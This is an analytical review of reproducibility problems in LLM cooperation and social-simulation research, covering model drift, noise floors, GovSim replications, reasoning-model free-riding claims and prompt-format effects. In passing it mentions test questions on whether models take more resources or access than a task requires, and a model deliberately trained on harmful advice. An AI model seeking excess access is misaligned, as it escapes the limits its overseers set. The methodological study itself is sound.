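*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a change in a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In this experiment, an agent learns which of eleven answer styles, such as working step by step or using analogies, an evaluator prefers. In each round, the agent picks a style at random, a DeepSeek model writes an answer in that style, and GPT-4o compares it with a standard answer. A win raises the agent's probability of picking that style again, and a loss lowers it.

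Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. One agent trains only on visual tasks, while another trains on text tasks first. If *p* is an agent's final list of eleven probabilities, the measure is

γ = ‖*p*(text, then visual) − *p*(visual only)‖ / ‖*p*(visual only)‖

The vertical bars denote the length of a vector. A γ of zero means the earlier training left no trace. In May 2026, eight repetitions gave γ values between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.176. In June, eight more repetitions with the same snapshot name all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that an unannounced update to the model is the only plausible explanation, and that such measurements stay valid for only a few weeks.

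The exact zeros suggest a fault instead. Because the agents pick styles at random, two separate training sequences should almost never end with identical probabilities, even if GPT-4o had changed its preferences or started choosing at random. The probabilities would be identical if they had never changed, which could happen if GPT-4o's verdicts did not reach the program and the program skipped the update.

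Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. In a separate accuracy test with GPT-4o, both the accuracy and the measure of inequality between the eleven probabilities were 0.0. Zero inequality means all the styles were still equally likely. Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact" but kept the June zeros.

Two other batches with low averages consist almost entirely of zeros, plus a few normal values. With a Qwen model as evaluator, about 25 of 30 repetitions gave zero and the average was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. When DeepSeek evaluated its own answers, 29 of 30 repetitions gave zero and the other gave about 1. If the effect had only weakened, one would expect values in between. A program that sometimes fails would produce this split.

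The effect also returned on 27 June, when Liu tested the GPT-4o snapshot again and obtained averages between 0.95 and 1.25 in the two directions of training, with no zeros. If OpenAI had altered the snapshot after May, it would have had to undo the change within weeks. Both original batches had gone through an intermediary service called api2d, whereas the later runs used another service, DMXAPI. The paper calls one of these later runs an official API replication, but its limitations section says Liu did not attempt one.

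Liu reports *p* < 0.0001 for the difference between May and June. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a malfunction could still have caused the difference. The raw replies from June would show whether GPT-4o returned usable verdicts. Without them, this case is weak evidence that the model changed.

### A smaller shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6

Huang found a much smaller change. Models were asked for verdicts on moral dilemmas, each worded in many equivalent forms, and one measure was how strongly a model favoured whichever option came first. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, this preference changed by 0.091 over seven weeks, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. The model identifier in the records stayed the same.

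For comparison, Huang sent three other models the same prompts twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 per cent after two weeks, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6 per cent after 3 to 14 days. But each model's average moral position across all the dilemmas moved by less than 0.01.

The shift in Sonnet 4.6 is more than ten times as large as that, so it is probably not just random variation. The comparison is rough, since it involves different models and a different measure, and the shift comes from only eleven groups of matched questions.

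Nobody has identified the cause of the shift. Huang took both Sonnet 4.6 measurements through the same channel, so a switch between channels cannot explain it. Such a switch could have mattered because command-line programs add their own text to every prompt. The Claude program added about 115 tokens, and OpenAI's Codex program added about 1,072 tokens of tool descriptions. The shift could still come from a change within the channel, a change in how Anthropic serves the model, or an update to the weights, and people outside the company cannot tell these explanations apart.

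The drift also complicates one of Huang's comparisons. Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting about two weeks after testing its other three settings. As Huang acknowledges, some of the apparent effect of reasoning may therefore be due to drift. The same problem affects any study that tests one model in spring and another in summer. Testing all the models in the same weeks, in alternating order, largely avoids it.

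### Telling drift from noise

To establish that a model has changed, a researcher must first know how much its results vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan built a measuring procedure on this principle, using a fixed set of questions, for example 30 that test whether a model would take more resources or access than its task requires. Each question comes in six paraphrases, which makes 180 prompts. A second model classifies the answers.

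Kaplan has every model answer all the prompts twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 models and settings, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In two of the 40 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. He calculates these intervals from the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts, because answers to paraphrases of one question are not independent.

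The noise determines the smallest drift a study can reliably detect. Kaplan defines this as 2.8 standard errors of the difference. That is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent significance test, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of that size. On the resource questions, his procedure could detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. He would need four times as many questions to halve these figures. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

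The same formula applies to games. Suppose a team measures a cooperation rate near 50 per cent in May and again in June, with 400 independent runs each time. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/400), or 3.5 points, so the team can reliably detect only changes of about ten points or more. With 72 games on each date, the number Claude Opus 4.6 played in Affonso's cooperation games, the change would have to be at least about 23 points.

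Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for this calculation. In Huang's repeat test, about 14 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers changed, but the changes cancelled out and the average moved by only 0.001. Answers given about 14 days apart agreed 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for those given about three days apart, although only 126 pairs of answers had the shorter gap. If the model had been drifting steadily, the longer gap should have produced more disagreement.

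When another model scores the answers, the scorer may drift as well. A researcher can check this by keeping a fixed set of old answers, often called anchors, and having the scorer grade them again. The answers have not changed, so any shift in their grades beyond ordinary noise must come from the scorer. On a second pass, Kaplan's classifier gave 98.5 per cent of 600 replies the same label as before. Liu describes Li's anchor-based method, which correctly identified in all 240 test cases whether the scorer or the system had drifted.

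Multi-agent experiments could use anchors too. Small variations grow as a live game goes on, so two runs may differ widely even with the same model. A team could instead store a few game histories, show them to the model every month and record how often it cooperates next. This would measure the model's response without the feedback from other agents.

A fixed set of questions detects only the changes it covers. Kaplan trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, to create drift with a known cause. On the resource questions, the model scored almost the same with reasoning on as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off it gave the responsible answer 30 points less often. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the overall score did not change, although two traits clearly did. Kaplan used only two small models and produced all the drift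 himself, so his work shows that the procedure can detect known changes, but not how often developers make unannounced ones.

### When a model is withdrawn

All these checks require access to the model, and developers eventually withdraw their models, sometimes abruptly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o, and the company restored it for paying customers after protests. Each time a developer updates the model behind an alias, users can also lose access to the old version. If OpenAI did update gpt-5-chat-latest between August and October, repeating the SpiralBench test under that name could no longer check the August result.

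Researchers can't replicate a result exactly without the original model. They can run the experiment on a successor, but a different result is hard to interpret because the original finding may have been wrong or the two models may behave differently. The donor game experiment, for example, lacks a control to show whether selection or rewriting made the Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies more generous. That control has to be run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since running it on a newer Claude would answer the question only for the newer model.

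Good records preserve part of what is lost when models are no longer available. Huang's data package contains the prompt, reply and date of every trial (about 1.35 million in the main study). Other researchers can use it to check the calculations or try another analysis, but not to find out how a model would have answered a prompt that Huang never sent.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which is a better safeguard because anyone can download and keep a copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. Researchers can also inspect the probabilities behind each answer instead of estimating them from repeated samples. Huang checked the probabilities in two such models and found that the sampled answers matched them closely in one and fairly closely in the other.

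Identical weights can still produce different results. Kaplan ran the same unmodified Qwen model on different server instances and found differences of up to about 3 points. A researcher who uses somebody else's server may also unknowingly receive a compressed version of the model. To repeat an experiment closely, a team therefore has to keep the software and settings along with the weights.

Open weights let a team rerun an experiment on Llama 3.1 for decades, but the result will still be about Llama 3.1. Many businesses use GPT, Claude and Gemini as agents, and the weights of those models are private. If a study tests an open-weight model alongside them, later researchers can at least repeat that part. If that part replicates but newer closed models give different results, the difference is more likely to come from a change in the models than from a mistake in the original experiment.

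## Do claims about large models or reasoning models hold up?

Developers replace their models every few months, so a business would benefit from conclusions about all large models or all reasoning models, which would let it predict how next year's models will behave without testing them. Researchers have claimed that only the largest models can sustain a shared resource, but later experiments have refuted this. They have also claimed that reasoning models free-ride on what others contribute. The evidence for that comes from one developer's reasoning models, and experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model have not found the same effect.

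### Five agents and a lake

The claim about large models comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and reveals them, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A group succeeds if its lake lasts 12 months.

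With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, and the lake will be full again the next month. Each agent then catches 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the agents catch nothing more. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back, as long as the others do. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

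Piatti and colleagues say they tested 15 models but list 16: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, five Llama models from Meta, and two each from Mistral and Alibaba. They ran each model five times per scenario at a temperature of zero. GPT-4o sustained the resource in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. No other model in their main results succeeded. They conclude that only "the largest and most powerful LLMs" reach a sustainable outcome, and they attribute the failures to models being unable to work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

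These results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Qwen-110B, with 110 billion parameters (learned weights), is the only successful model whose size is public. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the number of parameters in their models, and the most powerful models are not necessarily the largest.

### Repeating the experiment

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment with about 70 hours of computing time. They used only the fishery scenario, in which models had originally done best, and ran each set-up three times. They left out Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen-72B and Qwen-110B because they needed too much computing power, and the Claude models because access cost too much. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B are also missing from their list of models.

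The eight remaining models all gave the same result as in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the lake stocked for 12 months in every run, and the other six emptied it within two. But the reproduction left out three of the five models that had originally succeeded, so it could not show where the boundary between success and failure lies. Three runs at a temperature of zero also provide less evidence than three independent runs would, because they tend to be very similar.

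Curvo and colleagues then added four models and tested two changes to the task. The first, called universalization, came from the original study. Its prompt tells agents the sustainable limit and asks them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. The second was a new scenario in which housemates must remove trash before the house becomes unlivable. The table gives the average number of months each group lasted, out of 12.

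| Model | Fishery | Fishery with universalization | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | not reported |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
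| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

(For the two Qwen models, the text of the paper contradicts its own tables. It describes the 7B model as doing worse with universalization, while the tables show a large improvement.)

The first column fits the original claim. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, performed almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, the small version of a successful model, failed in the first month.

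The other two columns suggest that the smaller models were able to cooperate. In the ordinary fishery, each GPT-4o-mini agent caught exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. With the universalization prompt, each caught the maximum of 120 tons over the year. These agents divided the fish fairly, and apparently failed only to calculate how many they could safely take.

Curvo and colleagues describe the trash scenario as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but eight of the eleven models they tested in it succeeded in every run. One of the eight was Llama-2-13B, which had emptied the lake in the first month even with the extra prompt. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. It may also matter that the agents empty the lake if they each take a fifth of the fish at once, but clean the house if they each remove a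 fifth of the trash.

### Smaller models that succeed

Two more teams repeated GovSim with newer models. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, 2025) reproduced the original pattern with model size. But when they added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs), models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

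Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found a counterexample to the claim about size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sustained the resource, while Llama-3-70B, which is five times as large, had failed in the ordinary fishery. They also attributed the benefit of universalization mainly to the numbers in the prompt rather than the moral principle. This is consistent with GPT-4o-mini's sudden improvement once its prompt contained the limit.

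By 2026 some of the smallest commercial models could manage the lake. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight recent models in a version of GovSim where each agent must obtain at least seven tons a month to stay in the game. In the easiest setting, without added rules, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs and GPT-5.4 Nano, a tier below it, in four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none, usually emptying the lake by the third month. Mistral Large 3 kept the lake from collapsing in all five runs but caught so little that most of its agents starved. Those runs would have counted as successes in the original GovSim, which has no minimum catch.

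Size may still matter within a family. The larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral kept the lake alive more often than the smaller ones, though Qwen's did not. With five runs per model, none of these differences is conclusive. Size tier is a poor guide to performance across developers, since OpenAI's smallest model did at least as well as Anthropic's middle one.

The rules of the game also affect which models succeed. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to its cap. Here GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all five runs. This task is easier because agents also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool. Taking another $3 earns an agent one point but reduces its share by 0.75 points, for a net gain of only 0.25 points.

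When Borah made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything that remains, GPT-4o still succeeded in all five runs. Its successor, GPT-5, failed in all five, although it had a perfect record when the agents were equal. How models rank at sharing a resource therefore depends on whether the agents are equal.

The original finding was right about most models of early 2024, but the word "largest" made it sound like a lasting fact about size when training methods were changing quickly. Researchers in this area still use older models, though. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a GovSim study from August 2026, uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

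### Do reasoning models free-ride?

The claim about reasoning models comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplies each pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.

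In one group, called the sanctioning institution, members then receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or use on each other. One token buys either a reward worth one token or a punishment that takes three tokens from the recipient. If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it gives. An agent therefore gains by contributing only if the others reward contributors or punish agents that don't contribute. Agents end each round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

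The researchers compared four "traditional" models with three reasoning models. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | traditional | 18.7 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | traditional | 14.9 | 0 | 5 |
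| DeepSeek-V3 | traditional | 14.3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | traditional | 13.7 | 0 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 30 | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7 | 5 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51 | 1 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69 | 5 |

For comparison, people in the human experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens.

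Every traditional model contributed more than every reasoning model. If contributions were unrelated to model type, the three reasoning models would fill the bottom three of seven places only one time in 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer alone cannot explain the gap either, because OpenAI also made two of the traditional models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

But "free-riders" describes only some of the reasoning models. It fits o1-mini, and o1-preview in the single run the researchers could afford. At medium effort, o3-mini agents never free-rode. They always joined the sanctioning institution and typically gave about half of their tokens, whatever the others did.

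Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also write that the traditional models consistently earned more than the reasoning models. However, GPT-4o-mini averaged 41.4 tokens per round, less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low and medium effort. To check their findings, the researchers varied the rules and the prompt for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the models with the highest and lowest contributions. These checks show that the results for those two models are stable, but not that the models in between would stay on their respective sides.

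The comparison of three versions of o3-mini is the closest thing in the study to a direct test of reasoning, and its results don't support the claim. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But the high-effort average combines mostly generous and selfish choices, with 66 per cent of contributions at 15 tokens or more and 30 per cent at five or fewer. There was only one run at that level, so the split could be an accident of how that game developed.

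### The same model with and without thinking

Some developers let users switch a model's extended reasoning, often called thinking, on or off. Comparing the two settings is a much better test of the effect of reasoning than comparing two different models, because the developer, weights, release date and training are the same in both settings and so can't explain a difference in behaviour.

Affonso included two such pairs. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. These models belong to the larger part of his study, so the margin of error on each difference is only about five to eight percentage points. Thinking could still have a small effect, but not one nearly as large as the gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o.

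These pairs do not disprove *Corrupted by Reasoning*, because the games are different. Affonso pooled ten cooperation games, none of which let agents choose between institutions. Thinking might lower contributions in one game and raise them in another, leaving the pooled rate unchanged.

The models without thinking also wrote out reasons before they chose. Affonso collected this visible text from every model, and allowed up to 4,096 tokens for an answer without thinking and 16,384 for one with it. He was therefore comparing some reasoning with more reasoning. The same is true of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where every agent had to justify its decision in words.

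Switching thinking off does not undo a model's training, either. Training a model to solve problems step by step may change how it treats other agents even when it answers immediately. The pairs test the effect of reasoning for longer before a decision, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw a conclusion about the current approach to improving LLMs, which includes the training. Testing that conclusion would require two copies of the same model, only one of which had gone through reasoning training.

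Rehm ran a broader matched comparison, with eight models from four developers. In the harshest version of his fishery, the lake shrinks until it can provide only 28 tons a month, while five agents need 35. The agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. He ran each model five times with thinking off and five with thinking on. The table shows in how many runs the lake and at least one agent lasted 12 months, and in how many of those nobody starved.

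| Model | Lake lasted: off | Lake lasted: on | Nobody starved: off | Nobody starved: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With thinking on, the number of runs without starvation rose from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. Rehm gives *p* = 0.006, treating the 40 pairs of runs as separate evidence. For a claim about models in general, it is better to count by model. Five models improved and three stayed the same, which gives *p* = 0.06. The lake's survival improved with four models and got worse with two, so even the direction of the effect depended on the model. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the largest decline, and its runs with thinking lasted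 fewer than three months on average. The group had overfished in only 11 per cent of the completed months, so it is hard to tell what went wrong.

Survival here is also a strange kind of cooperation, because in all eleven successful runs with thinking, the agents passed laws that removed members of the group. A model that is quicker to expel others when food runs out is not obviously a better partner, and it could still free-ride in a public goods game.

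### When reasoning pays

The GovSim reproductions found that reasoning models managed a shared resource well, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that they contributed less in a public goods game. Both results could be right if reasoning makes models respond more closely to incentives. In GovSim, groups that hold back catch six times as much fish as groups that empty the lake at once. In the public goods game, a model gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes unless other players reward it.

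*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) based their choices more heavily on their partner's strategy than its non-reasoning models did. A partner's displayed emotions had no significant overall effect on the reasoning models. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best for both players, the reasoning models cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning ones. That suggests they understood the game better, not that they were more or less selfish. But the experiment had no matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the reasoning models' more recent training might explain the differences.

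Rehm notes that his result conflicts with several reports that more capable models cooperate less, including *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). That study analyses 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, but it tested eight models, so its sample size for a claim about capability is eight.

### What else differs between the classes

All three reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* came from OpenAI, which released them within about half a year, and two were small versions. Reasoning might have lowered their contributions, but so might other differences between them and the models they were compared with, such as their size or how OpenAI trained them.

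Affonso's figures show how misleading such a comparison can be. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from before reasoning became standard, while OpenAI and Google built GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash to reason before answering. Between those releases, cooperation fell sharply among OpenAI's models and rose sharply among Google's. A researcher who tested only one developer's models might conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation or that it increases it, depending on the developer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because each developer also changed many other things.

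The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not well defined. Borah lists GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, although it reasons by default. Van Erven and colleagues treat Phi-4 as a reasoning model, while Silverio and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned, a label that fits almost any chatbot. Two studies can therefore appear to disagree about reasoning models only because they classified the same model differently.

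A single model's behaviour can also vary between set-ups as much as traditional and reasoning models are supposed to differ. The traditional model Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, contributing 94 per cent of its tokens. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions with reasoning off, however much of the game's history it could see. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time. A general claim about traditional models therefore needs evidence from several games as well as several models.

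A convincing test of the free-riding claim would run models from several developers in both the fishery and the public goods game, each with thinking on and off. If thinking lowered contributions in the public goods game but protected the fishery for most models, that would support the explanation based on incentives. If its effect varied by developer, it would be wrong to generalise about reasoning models as a class.

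## If wording changes one model's behaviour, will it change another's?

A change of wording that hardly affects one model can turn another from a cooperator into a defector. A team that wants to check that its result doesn't depend on the wording therefore needs to rerun the experiment with a rewritten prompt on all of its models, though it may test only one to save money.

When a change in wording affects two models differently, statisticians call it an interaction between wording and model. If a new wording lowers cooperation by 40 percentage points in both model A and model B, there is no interaction, and testing either model would have been enough. If it lowers cooperation by 40 points in A and by none in B, the interaction is 40 points, the difference between the two drops. This estimate combines the random errors of four averages instead of two, so a team needs twice as many runs per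 condition to measure an interaction as precisely as the effect of wording in one model.

### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Both agents ran on the same model and received the same persona, a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns and stays competitive. They wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bullet list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

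When they replaced the paragraph with the list, cooperation fell by 76 points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis the same team published in October, gives slightly different figures and includes the results for the table format. The last column below shows what a team that tested only one of the models might have concluded.

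| Model | List instead of prose (points) | Table instead of prose (points) | Likely conclusion from this model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | Lists destroy cooperation, but tables are harmless |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | Lists destroy cooperation, and tables reduce it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | Lists and tables reduce cooperation equally |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | Format hardly matters |

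The contrast between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 62 to 88 points). DeepSeek was somewhat sensitive to format too, as the table lowered its cooperation by nearly 8 points. The May paper's figure of 1 point covers only the change from prose to a list.

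All four models cooperated most when given the paragraph, although for GPT-5.2 the difference between the paragraph and the table was too small to be significant. The direction of the effect might therefore generalise better than its size.

The cause of the change may also differ between models. The three versions differ in layout and slightly in wording. The paragraph mentions staying competitive in a subordinate clause, while the list and the table make it a separate instruction. Gemini behaved almost identically with the list and the table, which suggests that it responded to the wording. GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list, although their wording is nearly the same, so it must have responded to the layout.

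The test harness could in principle produce similar results, because by default it records a defection if it cannot parse a reply after one retry. Ye and colleagues logged whether each reply could be parsed and published their data, so others can check whether this happened.

The persona probably makes the game unusually sensitive to wording. An agent that wants the highest long-term payoff has reasons both to cooperate and to exploit its partner, so a small change in wording may decide which it does. The 76-point shift is therefore better evidence that wording can have a large effect than that it usually does.

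### Moral language and the format of the history

Ye and colleagues also changed how they described the game. One version replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. This moral language raised cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 points. It raised DeepSeek's by 2.2 points, and the changes in Claude (up 0.8) and Gemini (down 9.0) were not significant. Another version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. It lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 6.7 points and raised Claude's by 3.3.

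The effect on GPT-5.2 also depends on how often the model cooperates without moral language. In the framing experiment, moral language raised cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard description was at most 80.7 per cent. In the persona experiment, however, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the same paragraph persona and an ordinary description of the game. The gap may be due to chance or to slight differences between the two descriptions. For example, the one in the framing experiment adds that the goal is to maximise total points. Moral language could have added at most 1.8 points to the higher baseline, so a model can appear insensitive to a prompt only because it already cooperates nearly all the time.

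The third change, which mattered much less, was to the record of earlier rounds. Agents saw it as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest differences were 13.8 points for Gemini, 6.2 for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek, but only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant. Gemini's results varied too much for 30 runs to show whether its difference was real.

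### Does interaction make the differences larger?

Agents react to each other, so a small effect of wording could grow over a game. If a list makes an agent slightly more likely to defect, its partner may retaliate, leading both to defect. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, random choice, always cooperating and always defecting. They compared the average size of the format's effect across these four with its size when the model played a copy of itself. They call a larger effect against the copy amplification and a smaller one attenuation.

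| Model | List vs prose: fixed strategies | List vs prose: copy of itself | Table vs prose: fixed strategies | Table vs prose: copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

(All figures are differences in cooperation, in percentage points.)

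The abstract highlights the comparison between prose and the list, where interaction amplified the effect in three models and damped it in DeepSeek. Between prose and the table, interaction amplified the effect only in Gemini and damped it in GPT-5.2 and Claude. So no model can be said to amplify the effect in general.

The two settings also differ in how the prompt describes the opponent, as well as in interaction. An agent facing a fixed strategy reads that its opponent follows an unknown fixed policy, while an agent facing a copy reads that the other player is another model with the same prompt framing. That sentence alone might change its behaviour.

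Something in the prompt almost certainly made GPT-5.2 with the table persona play differently against a player that always cooperates than against a copy of itself. Against the player that always cooperates, defecting earns 2 points more per round than cooperating. The May paper reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible, so with the table it must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself, it cooperated in 97 per cent of decisions with the same table. Even if all its defections came in the first of the ten rounds, at least 70 per cent of its first moves were cooperative. Nothing has happened yet when an agent makes its first move, so interaction cannot explain this difference. Giving agents the same description of the opponent in both settings would separate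 the effect of the prompt from the effect of interaction.

### A hundred agents on a social network

The second experiment in both papers simulates an echo chamber, in which people mostly engage with others who share their views. A hundred agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spend 15 rounds posting, reposting, replying or staying silent, and see only recent posts from their neighbours in a network. One outcome is the share of replies and reposts that stay within an opinion group. The other, called assortativity, compares that share with the one expected if agents ignored opinion:

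*r* = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If 60 per cent of interactions stay within groups and random mixing would give 40 per cent, *r* is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

In the May results for GPT-5.2, the within-group share rose from 46 to 54 per cent when the starting network linked slightly more like-minded agents. Changing which opinion group held the best-connected positions moved the share between 69 and 76 per cent, but had no significant effect on assortativity. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither making agents active more often nor letting them remember four rounds instead of two had a significant effect on either outcome.

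The October paper reports the reverse for two of these settings. More frequent activity raised GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.068, while the longer feed raised it by only 0.001, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.021 that excludes the May estimate of 0.030. Both papers list the same values for these settings, so the cause could be chance, a change in the program or a change in the model. Settings reported as harmless may therefore affect the results of a rerun, even if the model has the same name.

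Applying such a list to other models is even less safe. A longer memory still had no significant effect on GPT-5.2 in October, but it raised assortativity by 0.063 in Claude, 0.080 in Gemini and 0.092 in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which replaced V3.2 in this experiment. A team that had tested only GPT-5.2 might have left memory length out of its checks on the other three.

Writing the persona in prose instead of bullet points lowered the within-group share by 5.1 points in GPT-5.2 and 2.3 in Gemini, but raised it by 1.0 in Claude and 7.2 in DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action under both formats in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1 per cent. The format seems to have affected whom they answered more than whether they answered. The 55.1 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, though, because targets would also diverge between two runs with the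 same format.

### Forty descriptions of the same game

Two or three wordings are a small sample of the ways to describe a game. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven one-round games, varying the story and style but keeping the rules and payoffs the same. They tested whether a rule that predicts a model's choices under some descriptions also predicts them under another, a property they call behavioural portability.

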